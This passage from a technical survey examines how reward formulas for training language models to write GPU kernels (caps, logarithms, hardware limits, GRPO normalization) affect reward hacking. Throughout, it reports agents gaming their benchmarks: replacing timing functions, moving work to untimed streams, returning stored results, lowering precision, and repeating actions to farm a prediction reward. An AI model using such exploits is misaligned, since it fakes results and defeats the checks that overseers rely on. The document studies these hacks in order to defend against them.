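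Genuine and false speedups still overlap when measured against a stronger baseline. FlashInfer, a library of expert-written kernels, is 52 times as fast as PyTorch on the token-selection task and 47 times as fast on the mixture-of-experts task. Measured against FlashInfer, the genuine token-selection kernel is about 21 times as fast, and a false 1000x speedup over PyTorch on the mixture-of-experts task also becomes about 21x.

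Luo and colleagues responded by adding a ban on stored results and similar shortcuts to every agent's prompt, but they don't report how often agents broke it. CUDA-L1's developers had concluded that prompt instructions could not solve their own timing problem.

### Limits calculated from the hardware

Instead of choosing one number for every task, a harness can calculate the shortest time the GPU would need for each. Nvidia's benchmark *SOL-ExecBench* does this for 235 tasks drawn from 124 AI models. "SOL" stands for "speed of light", an engineering term for the fastest time the hardware allows:

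T_limit = max(arithmetic operations / peak arithmetic rate, bytes moved / memory bandwidth)

One example in the paper is a matrix multiplication followed by an addition. It has to move about 126 megabytes, which takes 0.016 milliseconds at the B200's 8 terabytes per second. The arithmetic takes longer, 0.06 milliseconds, so the full calculation can't finish faster than that. A kernel timed at 0.01 milliseconds has either skipped some of the calculation or run some of it without being timed.

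A kernel can legitimately skip some of the calculation. Nvidia's tool uses the shapes of the inputs and not their values, so it can miss algebraic shortcuts, as *SOL-ExecBench* acknowledges. The error can be large, as in the diagonal-matrix task. Scaling the rows of a 4096-by-4096 matrix of 16-bit numbers means reading and writing a total of 67 megabytes, which an H100 can do in about 0.02 milliseconds. A limit of 0.138 milliseconds, calculated for the full multiplication, would reject a legitimate kernel for being seven times too fast. It would also reject CUDA-L1's 120x kernel that returns prepared zeros. Both kernels do less work than the shapes imply, so the limit does not distinguish the useful shortcut from the prepared zeros.

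The limit also has to match the timing conditions. *SOL-ExecBench* fixes the B200's clock at 1,500 MHz, but Amazon's *CompoundingKernel*, which used the benchmark's tasks, let its own GPUs run at up to about 1,965 MHz. If a harness applied a limit calculated for 1,500 MHz to a GPU running at 1,965 MHz, a legitimate matrix multiplication at 80% of the GPU's full speed would appear to beat the limit. Nvidia's harness also clears the GPU's cache before each timed run. Without that step, a kernel could read its inputs from the cache faster than the memory bandwidth in the formula allows.

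For these reasons, Nvidia treats a time below the limit as a reason to investigate both the kernel and the limit. That is practical for a benchmark, but a training run that scores thousands of kernels needs an automatic decision, and any wrong decision affects how the model is updated.

Even an accurate limit can let false speedups through. *CompoundingKernel* estimates that a perfect kernel would average about 10 times the speed of Nvidia's optimized PyTorch baseline on the benchmark's single and merged operations, and 38 times on its low-precision tasks. Amazon's best kernels averaged 4.04x on single operations, so a typical exploit on those tasks could show twice that speedup and stay within the limit. These averages can't serve as thresholds for individual kernels, because Amazon's fastest kernel ran at 1062x and passed the official site's checks.

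### How many exploits look implausible?

Nvidia's developers tested their benchmark with agents that optimize kernels and rejected 589 submissions (14.5%) for exploiting the harness or breaking its rules. The table shows the most common kinds of rejected submission.

| Exploit | Submissions | Share of all submissions |
|---|---|---|
| Computing in lower precision than the task requires | 259 | 6.4% |
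| Replacing the timing functions | 134 | 3.3% |
| Moving work to a stream the timer doesn't measure | 100 | 2.5% |
| Returning stored results | 67 | 1.6% |

*SOL-ExecBench* doesn't give the speeds these submissions reported, so we can't tell how many a plausibility rule would have caught, though the kinds of exploit give some idea. A kernel that replaces the timing functions can report any time, and one that returns stored results can appear almost instantaneous. A kernel that lowers precision, however, really does run in the measured time. Switching from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers halves the data, so a kernel limited by memory bandwidth speeds up by at most a factor of about two. Matrix multiplications can gain more by moving to specialized units, but only a kernel that was already close to the rule's limit would then cross it.

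Lower precision accounts for 44% of the rejected submissions. If few of those looked too fast, a plausibility rule would have caught little more than 56% of the rejected submissions, even if all the others reported impossible times. Nvidia's developers instead used specific checks for each method, such as verifying that the timing functions were unchanged, and had a language model read the code.

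A speedup from lower precision can look ordinary, as one of Amazon's kernels shows. The task was to run part of an image model's training calculation in 32-bit numbers. A kernel that used 16-bit arithmetic ran 5.73 times as fast as the baseline and passed the benchmark's official tests, but its rounding errors were too large on some additional input sizes. Two rounds of fixes reduced the speedup to 4.17x, so the lower precision had made the kernel about 1.4 times as fast. The search later found a descendant of the corrected kernel that ran at 15.20x, which would have looked far more suspicious than the faulty kernel if judged by speed alone.

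Another exploit in the same project produced an even smaller gain. For about a third of the run on one low-precision task, the leading kernels timed several variants of themselves when first called and kept the fastest. The developers later classed this as a reward hack and banned it. Removing it lowered the speedup from 25.36x to 23.88x, a 6% drop. No speed threshold could detect a gain that small, but under an uncapped reward it is enough to rank a kernel above an otherwise identical one without the exploit.

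### The hardware limit as a score

*SOL-ExecBench* also uses the limit to score kernels. With T_b as the baseline's time and T_k as the kernel's, the score is:

S = (T_b − T_limit) / [(T_k − T_limit) + (T_b − T_limit)]

A kernel that matches the baseline scores 0.5, one that reaches the hardware limit scores 1, and an incorrect one scores 0. As a training reward, this score would act like a cap set separately for each task, but it would still need a rule for times below the limit. If the baseline takes 100 microseconds and the limit is 50, a false measurement of 10 microseconds scores 5, and the score grows without bound as the measured time approaches zero. The official site appears to cap the score at 1.

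Amazon's developers did not use this score as their search reward because it "flattens out at high speedups". They instead used the uncapped geometric mean of the speedup ratios over a task's inputs. The next table shows the difference on a task where a perfect kernel would run at 38x.

| Speedup over the baseline | Speedup reward | Hardware-limit score |
|---|---|---|
| 1x | 1 | 0.50 |
| 2x | 2 | 0.67 |
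| 6.25x | 6.25 | 0.88 |
| 27.36x | 27.36 | 0.99 |
| 38x, the hardware limit | 38 | 1.00 |

The search that improved one kernel from 6.25x to 27.36x would have raised the score by only 0.11, less than the 0.17 for going from 1x to 2x. Because the score flattens at high speedups, it also limits the reward for an exploit. A false 38x speedup gets 0.33 more than a real 2x speedup under the score, compared with 36 more under the speedup reward.

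Amazon's choice is less risky than it would be in training, because the language model's weights never change. The reward helps decide which kernels the agents develop further, and the developers can remove an exploit from the search once they find it. Late in the run, they also replaced raw speedup in the ranking with a version of the hardware-limit score, capped at 1 and calculated from their own timings.

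## AMDKernelVault and other logarithmic rewards

Several projects reward the logarithm of the speedup ratio. Like the hardware-limit score, this reward flattens at high speedups. The next table compares the plain base-2 logarithm with two speed terms built on it, one from CUDAPERF (a system published in July 2026) and one from AMDKernelVault (a project at the chipmaker AMD).

| Measured speedup | Base-2 logarithm | CUDAPERF | AMDKernelVault |
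|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5x | −1.00 | −0.50 | none |
| 1.05x | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.002 |
| 2x | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.38 |
| 4x | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.50 |
| 16x | 4.00 | 4.00 | 1.50 |
| False 1000x | 9.97 | 4.00 | 1.50 |

Taking the logarithm of the speedup cuts the reward gap between a false 1000x speedup and a genuine 2x speedup from 998 to about 9. The exploit still gets the higher reward, because a logarithm always rises with its input.

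A logarithm also turns a ratio into a difference: log(T_reference / T_kernel) = log T_reference − log T_kernel. If all the kernels in a group share one measurement of the reference, that measurement adds the same amount to every correct kernel's reward. With a base-2 logarithm, a disturbance that doubles the reference's time raises each of these rewards by 1 and leaves the gaps between them unchanged, whereas under a raw ratio it would double the gaps. An error in a kernel's own time, whether from noise or an exploit, doesn't cancel.

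*Pearl* (2025), which trains a system to choose a series of code transformations, uses the logarithm because the speedups of successive steps multiply, while reinforcement learning adds up rewards. A 2x step followed by a 1.5x step gives a 3x speedup, and the base-2 logarithms of the two steps, 1 and 0.58, add up to 1.58, the logarithm of 3. *Pearl* also mentions the logarithm scales down high values that could destabilize training.

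The geometric mean in *CompoundingKernel* has a related effect because it amounts to averaging logarithms over a task's inputs. With ten inputs, a false 1000x speedup on one and 1x on the others gives a geometric mean of about 2x, compared with an arithmetic mean of about 101x. An exploit that produces a false 1000x on every input still gets the full 1000x.

The logarithm of the speedup is negative for any kernel slower than the reference. If failures earned 0, a wrong kernel would score higher than a correct one running at 0.9x the reference speed. Projects therefore add a bonus for correctness or give failures a negative reward.

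### A comparison with the raw ratio

*DRTriton* compared the logarithm with the raw ratio and three powers of that ratio. Each run started from the same fine-tuned 1.5-billion-parameter model and trained it on single-operation tasks.

| Speed reward | Correct | Correct and faster than PyTorch |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithm | 42.3% | 18.6% |
| Ratio to the power 0.25 | 38.1% | 14.4% |
| Ratio to the power 0.5 | 30.9% | 5.2% |
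| Ratio to the power 0.75 | 30.9% | 2.1% |
| Raw ratio | 32.0% | 3.1% |

The percentages are consistent with a test set of 97 tasks. If so, the logarithmic reward produced 10 more correct kernels and 15 more fast ones than the raw ratio, but only four more of each than the 0.25 power.

*DRTriton* separates the correct answers to each task from the incorrect ones and divides a total weight of 1 among the correct ones in proportion to exp(reward / 0.1), instead of using advantages of the kind described so far. With a natural logarithm, each weight is proportional to the tenth power of the speedup. A 2x kernel therefore gets 1,024 times the weight of a 1x kernel, and a false 4x gets 1,024 times the weight of a genuine 2x. In a group of seven genuine 2x kernels and one false 4x, the false 4x would get 99% of the weight. The logarithm gives almost no protection here, even against a modest false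 speedup.

The logarithm may have done better in the experiment because it separates slow kernels more sharply. Going from 0.25x to 0.5x multiplies a kernel's weight by 1,024 under the logarithm but only by 12 under the raw ratio. More than half of the correct kernels were slower than PyTorch even after the best run, so most of the early learning probably took place in that range. Weaker separation of fast kernels cannot explain the logarithm's advantage, because the 0.25 power separates them even less sharply over the range of ordinary speedups and produced worse results.

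*DRTriton* also swaps each generated kernel for one that does nothing, to check that the program depends on the generated kernel. The paper does not report a cheating rate for any of the five rewards.

### CUDAPERF: a ceiling at 16x

CUDAPERF, from Iowa State University and Cisco, translates C or PyTorch programs into CUDA. *Multi-turn RL with Structural and Performance Aware Rewards for CUDA Kernel Generation* defines its execution reward as follows:

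| Result | Reward |
|---|---|
| Does not compile | −3 |
| Compiles, but passes only a share p of the tests | −2 · (1 − p) |
| Passes every test | clip(log₂ S, −0.5, 4) − 0.5 · cv |

S is the speedup. The clip limits the logarithm to between −0.5 (a speedup of 0.71x) and 4 (16x). The last term penalizes kernels whose running times vary, where cv is the standard deviation of those times divided by their mean.

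The penalty for failed tests is mild when a kernel fails only a few. A kernel that fails one test in five gets −0.4, while a correct kernel at 0.7x or below gets −0.5, so a wrong kernel can score higher than a slow one. The penalty for unsteady times does not catch an exploit that reports the same false time on every run, and it can lower the reward for a legitimate kernel. If four runs take 1 millisecond and a disturbance makes the fifth take 5, the median is still 1 but the kernel loses 0.44.

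This reward also includes a second score, which comes from a small neural network. The developers trained the network to tell the fastest quarter of working kernels from the slowest quarter, using features of the code such as memory access patterns and the number of threads per block. The score doesn't depend on timing, so a false speedup doesn't raise it. But kernels that fail the tests also receive the score, and the clip on the speedup doesn't limit it.

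CUDAPERF uses standard GRPO with 16 samples, so it divides advantages by the standard deviation. The next table shows how little the logarithm and the ceiling affect an exploit after this division. It leaves out the structural score and uses a group of only four correct kernels.

| Kernel | Raw ratio | Logarithm | Logarithm with ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1x | −0.58 | −0.70 | −0.88 |
| 1.4x | −0.58 | −0.58 | −0.57 |
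| 2x | −0.58 | −0.45 | −0.24 |
| False 1000x | +1.73 | +1.73 | +1.69 |

The transforms help the model distinguish the three legitimate kernels, which get almost identical advantages under the raw ratio. Training still discourages all three, and it encourages the exploit about as strongly as it does with the raw ratio.

The formula divides a CPU program's time by the kernel's, so a 16x ceiling is less generous than it would be if the baseline were PyTorch on a GPU. If an ordinary GPU version is already 8 times as fast as the CPU program, the ceiling allows only a further doubling.

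The developers don't report how many kernels reach the 16x ceiling, but their average speedups allow a rough estimate. With five attempts per task, the geometric mean was 11.02x on their own C programs, 9.02x on BabelTower, another set of C programs, and 6.41x on KernelBench. With one attempt, the means were 3.1x, 2.5x and 1.9x. If the logarithms of the speedups follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.5 doublings, about 36% of the five-attempt results on the developers' C programs would reach the ceiling, and 19% of those on KernelBench. For single attempts, the shares would be about 6% and 2%. The ceiling would rarely affect a first attempt, but could often affect the best kernels.

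The ablation compares the two parts of the reward:

| Training reward | C programs | BabelTower | KernelBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural score only | 75%, 6.9x | 81%, 4.6x | 76%, 3.7x |
| Execution reward only | 81%, 9.3x | 87%, 6.1x | 84%, 4.3x |
| Both | 89%, 11.02x | 94%, 9.02x | 93%, 6.41x |

Each cell gives the share of tasks solved within five attempts and the geometric mean speedup. Before training, the same model solved 56% of the KernelBench tasks, with a mean speedup of 0.53x. Both parts of the reward evidently helped, but no run removed the logarithm or changed the clip, so the gains can't be credited to either.

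### AMDKernelVault: a squared logarithm

AMD's developers built a large collection of kernels for their company's GPUs and used it to train Qwen3-8B, an open model. The reward in *AMDKernelVault* has three parts. A kernel earns 0.4 if it compiles, another 1.0 if its output is correct, and a speed bonus of:

min(0.375 · (log₂ s)², 1.5)

Here s is the speedup, and the bonus applies only when s is at least 1. Without that condition, squaring the logarithm would remove its minus sign and give a kernel at 0.5x the same bonus as one at 2x. The bonus reaches its cap at 4x, where the logarithm is 2 and its square is 4, so the maximum reward is 2.9.

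The paper's example of an attention kernel with a 2.17x speedup confirms the formula. The base-2 logarithm of 2.17 is 1.118, its square is 1.249, and multiplying that by 0.375 gives 0.47. Adding 1.4 for compiling and correctness gives 1.87, the reward the paper reports.

Squaring makes the bonus almost flat near 1x. A measured speedup of 1.03x, which noise alone could produce, earns 0.0007, compared with 0.043 under a plain base-2 logarithm. At 1.1x the bonus is still only 0.007. The model therefore gains very little from noise or exploits that inflate its measured speed by a few percent, but it also gains very little from a real 10% improvement.

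Squaring the logarithm undoes most of its compression at higher speedups. The bonus rises by 0.38 from 1x to 2x, by 0.57 from 2x to 3x and by 0.56 from 3x to 4x. The formula is nearly linear between 2x and 4x, so limiting large values depends almost entirely on the cap. Without the cap, a false 1000x speedup would earn a bonus of 37.2, almost four times its plain logarithm.

The effect on training depends on how the rewards become advantages. AMD's developers only subtract the group mean. In their Triton training, a group has eight samples. If one is an exploit with a false 1000x speedup and the other seven earn 0, the exploit's advantage is:

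- with the cap, 2.9 · 7/8 = 2.54
- without the cap, 38.6 · 7/8 = 33.8

Under standard GRPO the advantage would be 2.65 either way, as in the Kevin example. The cap also protects legitimate kernels in groups that also contain an exploit, as it does in Dr. Kernel's training, although the exploit still gets the largest advantage.

### Why AMD's developers switched off normalization

The developers had two problems with sparse rewards early in training. The first was that in some groups every answer earned the same reward, so every advantage was 0. They calculate that this happens in about 61% of groups when the success rate is 6%, rewards are pass-or-fail and each group has eight samples. Removing the division doesn't fix this, but the 0.4 reward for compiling does, at least when some of the failed kernels compile and others don't.

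The second problem was groups with nearly equal rewards. Dividing by a very small standard deviation turns tiny reward differences into large updates, and the developers report that training collapsed until they stopped dividing by such small values. Their training schedule made these groups more common because it put tasks of similar difficulty together and many successful kernels earned rewards close to 1.4.

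Dividing by the standard deviation would also have cancelled the benefit of squaring. If seven kernels run at exactly 1x and noise makes an eighth measure 1.05x, the eighth kernel's reward is only 0.002 higher. Subtracting the mean gives it an advantage of 0.0016. Standard GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which raises the advantage to 2.65, ignoring the small constant in the denominator. The noise would then count as much as one success in a group with seven failures.

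*AMDKernelVault* summarizes how sensitive training was to each choice in a table of ratings:

| Choice | Sensitivity | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|
| Partial credit for compiling | High | Raises the share of usable training signal from near zero to about 44% |
| No division by the standard deviation | Critical | Advantages of about 0.5 instead of about 0.00000001 |
| Compile credit of 0.2 or 0.4 | Low to medium | Both work, but 0.4 gives more early signal |
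| Cap on the speed bonus | Low | Steadies late training against noisy speedups above 15x |

The table is qualitative and gives no final scores for runs under different settings. The figures for normalization are also hard to reconcile with the formulas. Dividing by the standard deviation of rewards this small can't shrink an advantage from 0.5 to almost nothing, and if all the rewards are equal, the advantages are 0 with or without the division. The reported collapse of training is better evidence for the choice than these figures.

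The low rating for the cap concerns timing outliers, which the developers give as their reason for having it. A noisy speedup reading of 15x would earn a reward of 7.1 without the cap and 2.9 with it. The developers didn't test the cap against exploits, and they don't report a rate of cheating during training.

The paper describes the cap as a conservative safeguard because typical speedups during training were well below it. But four of its five worked examples exceed the 4x cap, so a 5.18x kernel and a 9.13x kernel both earn 2.9, the same reward as a false 1000x speedup.

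Reinforcement learning improved both correctness and speed. On TritonBench-G, a set of 184 kernels, the share of tasks the model solved within three rounds rose from 10.3% to 33.2%, and the average speedup of its correct kernels rose from 1.19x to 1.46x. A 1.46x kernel gets a speed bonus of only 0.11, so most of its reward still comes from compiling and being correct. An exploit at the cap earns 1.39 more, which leaves a clear incentive to cheat.

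If noise is the only concern, a project can remove it from the measurement and leave the reward uncapped. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this for C++ programs by running them in the processor simulator gem5. The same program always gets the same simulated time, however busy the machine is, so noise can't create a false speedup. The reward for a program that passes every test is its raw speedup ratio, and the method is designed to learn from rare high values. A program can still get a high score by exploiting weak tests.

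### KernelPro: a logarithm that guides a search

KernelPro, an Amazon system, uses the logarithm to guide a search, not to train the model. *Optimizing CUDA like a Human* (Gai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how KernelPro's agents write kernels, study their performance and improve them. The search arranges the kernels in a tree, where each new kernel is usually a revision of an earlier one. A correct kernel gets a reward equal to the natural logarithm of its speedup, an incorrect one gets −2, and one that crashes or doesn't compile gets −3.

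These penalties nearly always rank a correct kernel above a wrong one. The exception is a correct kernel that runs below about 0.14x, where the logarithm falls under −2. KernelPro's first attempt at a difficult kernel for a mixture-of-experts model ran at 0.07x, which has a logarithm of −2.66. Eighteen iterations later, the search had reached 1.23x, so a very slow kernel can be a useful starting point.

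The system decides which branch to develop by comparing:

mean reward + √2 · √(ln N_parent / N_branch)

N is the number of visits, and the second term favours branches that the search has rarely tried. Gai and colleagues use the logarithm so that speedups of 100x don't dominate the tree, but an exploit still can. If one branch has a genuine speedup of 2x and another has a false speedup of 100x, their mean rewards are 0.69 and 4.61. If the genuine branch has had one visit and every revision in the other keeps the exploit, the search needs about 2,800 visits before the second term makes up the difference, while a typical run has 30 iterations with two candidates each. With a raw ratio the gap would be 98, and in practice the search would never return to the genuine branch.

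Using measured speedups instead of a model's rating of its own work prevents the model from raising its score by overrating itself. Gai and colleagues write that this eliminates the risk of reward hacking, but CUDA-L1's timing exploit inflated a measured speedup, and KernelPro's formula would reward a kernel with an inflated speedup as a success.

A low cap would also remove much of KernelPro's reported speedup. Its geometric mean on KernelBench Level 2 was 4.69x, which falls to 4.26x if each task is capped at 100x and to 2.61x if each is capped at 5x. Gai and colleagues attribute the extreme values to inefficient reference programs. Five tasks at almost 700x would account for the drop at the 100x cap. A logarithmic reward distinguishes kernels that fast from one at 5x, while a cap of 5 would give them all the same reward.

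As in *CompoundingKernel*, an exploit can't make the model more likely to cheat on later tasks, but it can still determine the result of the current one. The system returns the best correct kernel in the whole tree, and taking the logarithm doesn't change which kernel has the highest measured speedup.

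## Experiments on how reward normalization changes hacking

How much a cap weakens an exploit depends on whether training divides advantages by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, but none of the kernel projects trained the same model both ways and counted the exploits. Related comparisons on other tasks seem to conflict. The division made hacking worse in several experiments, but in another, standard GRPO, which divides, resisted hacking better than a method that doesn't.

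### A small reward amplified among failures

Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, trained Qwen3 models with GRPO on ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks. The model has up to 50 steps per task and earns 10 for success and 0 for failure. Because successes are rare early in training, Wang added a reward for predicting the next observation, including the model's location. At each step this reward is 0.1 times the change in prediction accuracy. The changes add up to at most 1 over an attempt, so the extra reward totals at most 0.1, or 1% of the reward for success.

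The models found an exploit that Wang had not planted. Predictions are easiest where nothing changes, so a model can make its predictions accurate by staying put and repeating the same action. The "dark room" in the title refers to an old puzzle about why an agent that tries to avoid surprise doesn't just sit in the dark.

Wang's first proposition explains how such a small reward can take over. In a group where every attempt fails, the total reward of attempt i is:

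R_i = C + λ · s_i − p_i

C is the task reward that all the failed attempts share, λ is the coefficient of 0.1, s_i is the total change in prediction accuracy, and p_i is a penalty for invalid actions. If differences in prediction outweigh differences in the penalty, dividing by the standard deviation gives:

A_i ≈ (s_i − mean(s)) / std(s)

The coefficient λ cancels, so lowering it doesn't weaken the update unless the prediction reward becomes so small that the penalty or the small constant in the denominator dominates.

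Wang tested this with coefficients of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1. The largest advantages in failed groups were about 7.3, 9.1 and 7.2, respectively, and all three models ended with success rates of 0% or 1%. Advantages can get this large because Wang's software normalizes over every step of the four attempts in a group, which can be up to 200 samples.

The main test changed only the division by the standard deviation. The table gives success rates for the 4-billion-parameter model, first averaged over the last six checks during training, then from a final evaluation on 140 games.

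| Prediction reward | Division | Late in training | Final evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | 49.5% | 42.9% |
| Yes | Yes | 1.0% | 0.7% |
| Yes | No | 51.6% | 52.9% |
| No | No | 52.6% | 57.9% |

Without the division, the prediction reward contributed advantages of only about 0.1, and the model learned about as well as it did with no prediction reward. Each row is a single training run, but the 50-point gap is far larger than the differences between repeated runs of the ordinary baseline. Removing the division after the model had collapsed did not help, because every attempt was failing and training had no successes to reinforce.

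Wang also replaced the prediction reward with random noise of the same variance, which the model could not influence. With the division on, success fell to 23.4%, but the model never collapsed completely. Amplifying the noise therefore only slowed learning, whereas amplifying a reward that the model could game destroyed it. In kernel training, timing outliers resemble the noise because the model can't control them, and exploits resemble the reward it could game.

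### A large penalty that lost its force

In Wang's experiment, the division enlarged a small false reward. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Audit Where Hacks Pay* that it can also shrink a large penalty. They assume that one test can run on every answer but can be fooled by the model, while a second, reliable check can run on only some answers. They study which answers to check and what reward to give a hack that the check catches.

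One of their tasks is Countdown-Code, in which Qwen2.5-3B must combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target. The usual hack is to change the target in the model's own solution file. An answer that passes the reward's test earns 1.2, whether honest or a hack, and a well-formed answer that fails earns 0.2. In the other task, Qwen3-4B solves LeetCode programming problems and can hack the test by supplying its own testing function. Both experiments started from models that already hacked in about a quarter of their answers and trained them for 40 more steps.

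Li, Wang and colleagues give a caught hack a reflected penalty of 2b − a, where a is the reward for passing and b is the reward for failing. In Countdown-Code this is 2 × 0.2 − 1.2, or −0.8. A caught hack is then as far below a failure as an uncaught hack is above it, so in a group that contains only hacks and failures, catching the hacks reverses the sign of every advantage. If caught hacks got the same reward as failures, all the rewards in such a group would be equal and every advantage would be 0, so the model would learn nothing from the catch.

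They compare several ways of choosing which answers to check:

- Fewest passes first: check every passing answer in the groups with the fewest passes, until the budget runs out. A hack gains most in these groups. In a group of 16, its advantage is 3.75 if no other answer passes, but 0.97 if eight answers pass.
- Random groups: check whole groups in random order, with the same budget and penalty.
- Random answers with a scaled-up penalty: check each passing answer with a fixed probability, and enlarge the penalty to make up for the hacks that escape. The usual name is inverse-propensity weighting. With a 28% chance of a check, a caught hack in Countdown-Code gets 1.2 + (−0.8 − 1.2)/0.28, or −5.94. Averaged over caught and uncaught cases, a hack's reward is −0.8, the same as if every answer were checked.

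The next table shows how often the Countdown-Code model hacked in the last ten steps of training, with one run per cell.

| Audit method | With division | Without division |
|---|---|---|
| Fewest passes first | 0.08% | 0.00% |
| Random answers, scaled-up penalty | 19.06% | 0.82% |

The scaled-up penalty works by being large, so it is much less effective with the division. In a group of four hacks and four failures, if the audit catches one hack, that hack's advantage is −5.75 without the division but only −2.42 with it. If the audit catches none, each hack's advantage is +0.50 without the division and +0.94 with it. The division therefore shrinks the updates that punish hacks and enlarges those in which the audit catches none. Averaged over the possible outcomes of the audit, a hack in this group has an advantage of −0.50 without the division and +0.03 with it.

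Checking the groups with the fewest passes avoids this problem because it covers whole groups and uses the unscaled penalty. That penalty reverses the advantages in a group of hacks and failures, whether or not training divides the advantages. In three runs without the division, hacking ended at 0.12% or less. The share of correct answers late in training was also 4 to 11 percentage points higher than with the division, though the answers became longer.

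In the LeetCode experiments, which all used the division, hacking depended on which groups were checked and on the penalty for caught hacks. Checking the groups with the fewest passes brought hacking close to zero within about ten steps in all three runs. Checking random groups left it at 36% to 52%, compared with 53% in a run with no checks. When every passing answer was checked, hacking remained at 21%, 1% and 8% in three runs that gave caught hacks only the reward of a failure, but fell to zero with the reflected penalty.

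The exact size of the penalty mattered less than whether it fell below the reward for failure. LeetCode failures earn 0.5 and the reflected penalty is −2.5, but in one run a penalty of −0.25 also suppressed hacking. The formula predicts this because, in a group of only hacks and failures, the division cancels the size of the gap between their rewards and preserves only which reward is higher.

Removing the division also helped in a comparison on image generation. In *GARDO* (2025), models trained without it hacked their reward less and did better on quality measures that were not part of the training reward, while the training reward stayed high.

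### An extreme reward that normalization diluted

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) reached the opposite conclusion in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen3-VL models with 2, 4 and 8 billion parameters on questions about images. The models should answer harmless questions and refuse dangerous ones, but the researchers deliberately used a reward that ignores this distinction. One exact refusal sentence earns 5, other answers containing "sorry" or "cannot" earn 1, and everything else earns −1. Answers longer than 15 words lose points. A helpful answer to a harmless question therefore always earns less than the exact refusal sentence.

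One experiment compared GRPO, leave-one-out training and DAPO, a variant of GRPO with a different loss function. A larger model then judged how many answers were hacks, such as needless or generic refusals.

| Method | 2B model | 4B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 48–53% | 48–53% | 48–53% |
| DAPO | 67.2% | 48.5% | 45.5% |
| Leave-one-out | 67–68% | 67–68% | 67–68% |

Yao and colleagues report only the range across model sizes for GRPO and leave-one-out training. They say GRPO resists hacking because normalization "dilutes extreme reward signals", while leave-one-out advantages pass on the planted reward in full. They recommend GRPO when a reward may be exploitable, and advise against leave-one-out training.

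The arithmetic supports part of this explanation. Suppose one answer in a group of eight uses the exact planted sentence and the other seven earn −1. That answer's advantage is 6 with leave-one-out training and 2.65 with GRPO. If four answers use the sentence, each has an advantage of 3.43 with leave-one-out training and 1 with GRPO. GRPO's division by the standard deviation makes the update smaller in both groups, but the update still encourages the planted sentence and discourages everything else.

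GRPO may have learned the hack more slowly rather than resisted it, since half of its answers were already hacks. In the 2B runs its reward rose most slowly, and training lasted only two passes over 500 examples. Yao and colleagues didn't report a longer run that would show whether GRPO eventually catches up.

The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of normalization. Yao and colleagues included the penalty for drifting from the starting model in the reward for the leave-one-out runs, but not for GRPO. DAPO shared GRPO's other settings, which would include the division, yet the 2B model hacked as often under DAPO as under leave-one-out training. If DAPO did divide, that alone was not enough to prevent hacking.

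### When the division helps and when it hurts

Both effects occur because dividing by the standard deviation enlarges the advantages when the deviation is below 1 and shrinks them when it is above 1. The next table compares a small and a large false reward in a group of eight.

| Rewards in the group | Hack's advantage, mean only | Hack's advantage, GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Hack 0.1, seven failures 0 | 0.09 | 2.65 |
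| Hack 5, seven other answers −1 | 5.25 | 2.65 |

Dividing by the standard deviation makes the small false reward 30 times as strong and halves the large one. Wang's prediction reward resembles the first row because it was tiny and most early groups contained only failures. The planted refusal resembles the second row. An extreme false reward among genuine successes also resembles the second row, because it raises the standard deviation.

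The effect of the division also depends on the rewards in other groups, because each update combines many groups. In ALFWorld, a real success earned at least 100 times as much reward as good predictions could. Without the division, groups with a real success dominated training and the prediction reward hardly counted, whereas with it, a group of failures that differed only in their predictions could count as much as a group with a success. In the image experiment, the hack earned more than any honest answer, so removing the division could not make honest successes dominate.

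This difference may explain why leave-one-out training did so badly in one study but not in the other. With the prediction reward, Wang's leave-one-out run succeeded on 40.6% of games, close to the 44.8% it reached without that reward. A run with another method that divides by a group's standard deviation fell to 0%. The tasks also differ in other ways, since a single memorized sentence earns the maximum on every image question, whereas ALFWorld requires a long series of actions. Wang measured task success, while Yao and colleagues measured how many answers a judge considered hacks. Neither study tested this explanation directly by varying the size of the false reward both with and without the division.

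### Giving doubtful scores less weight

*STAR-GRPO* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) keeps a form of normalization but reduces the influence of rewards that look unreliable. It scores each answer with both the training reward and a separate check called the anchor. If the training score is suspiciously far above the anchor score, the answer gets a weight below 1, which falls exponentially as the gap grows.

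The weight must be applied before normalization, because a false reward also changes the advantages of the other answers. Suppose a group has seven honest answers with equal rewards and one hack with a higher reward and a weight of 0.1. Ordinary GRPO gives the hack an advantage of 2.65 and each honest answer −0.38. Multiplying the advantages by the weights afterwards lowers the hack's to 0.26 but leaves the honest answers at −0.38. STAR-GRPO uses the weights to calculate both the group's baseline and the advantages. The hack's advantage is then at most 0.1, and each honest answer's is within about 0.014 of zero, however large the false reward is.

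Tian and colleagues tested the method on two kinds of hack. In the first test, a mismatch between two models' vocabularies let nonsense text earn a high score. Ordinary GRPO raised that score from −1.9 to 9.6, and the model's answers grew to the maximum length. The STAR-GRPO model avoided this, but its training used a corrected score that the mismatch does not affect, so the weighting may explain little of the difference.

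The medical experiment is a fairer comparison, since both methods trained Qwen3-4B with the same reward, a score that a language model assigned using a rubric. An independent judge rated the STAR-GRPO model at 0.317 and the GRPO model at 0.271. The share of rubric points credited by the training judge but not by the independent judge was 22.0% with STAR-GRPO and 24.6% with GRPO. STAR-GRPO changes both the weights and the normalization formula, and neither experiment separates their effects.

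Tian and colleagues prove that the method also can't detect a hack that raises both scores equally. CUDA-L1's second GPU has the same limitation, so a useful anchor for kernels would need to measure time differently.

### What applies to kernels

The formulas also apply to kernel writing, because an advantage depends only on the rewards in the group. Wang's result supports Baronio and colleagues' explanation of how a weak model learned to copy the PyTorch reference, and it is another reason to stop dividing, as AMDKernelVault did.

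Removing the division would probably help kernel training less than it helped in ALFWorld. Real success there earned at least 100 times as much as the false reward, but kernel rewards have no such margin, because an exploit that passes the gate earns the same correctness bonus as a genuine kernel and usually at least as much for speed. Under Kevin's reward, a copy of the reference would keep more than half the weight of a genuine 2x kernel even without the division. An uncapped false speedup of 100x is closer to the planted refusal, and removing the division would make it far stronger. A project that stops dividing therefore needs a cap more.

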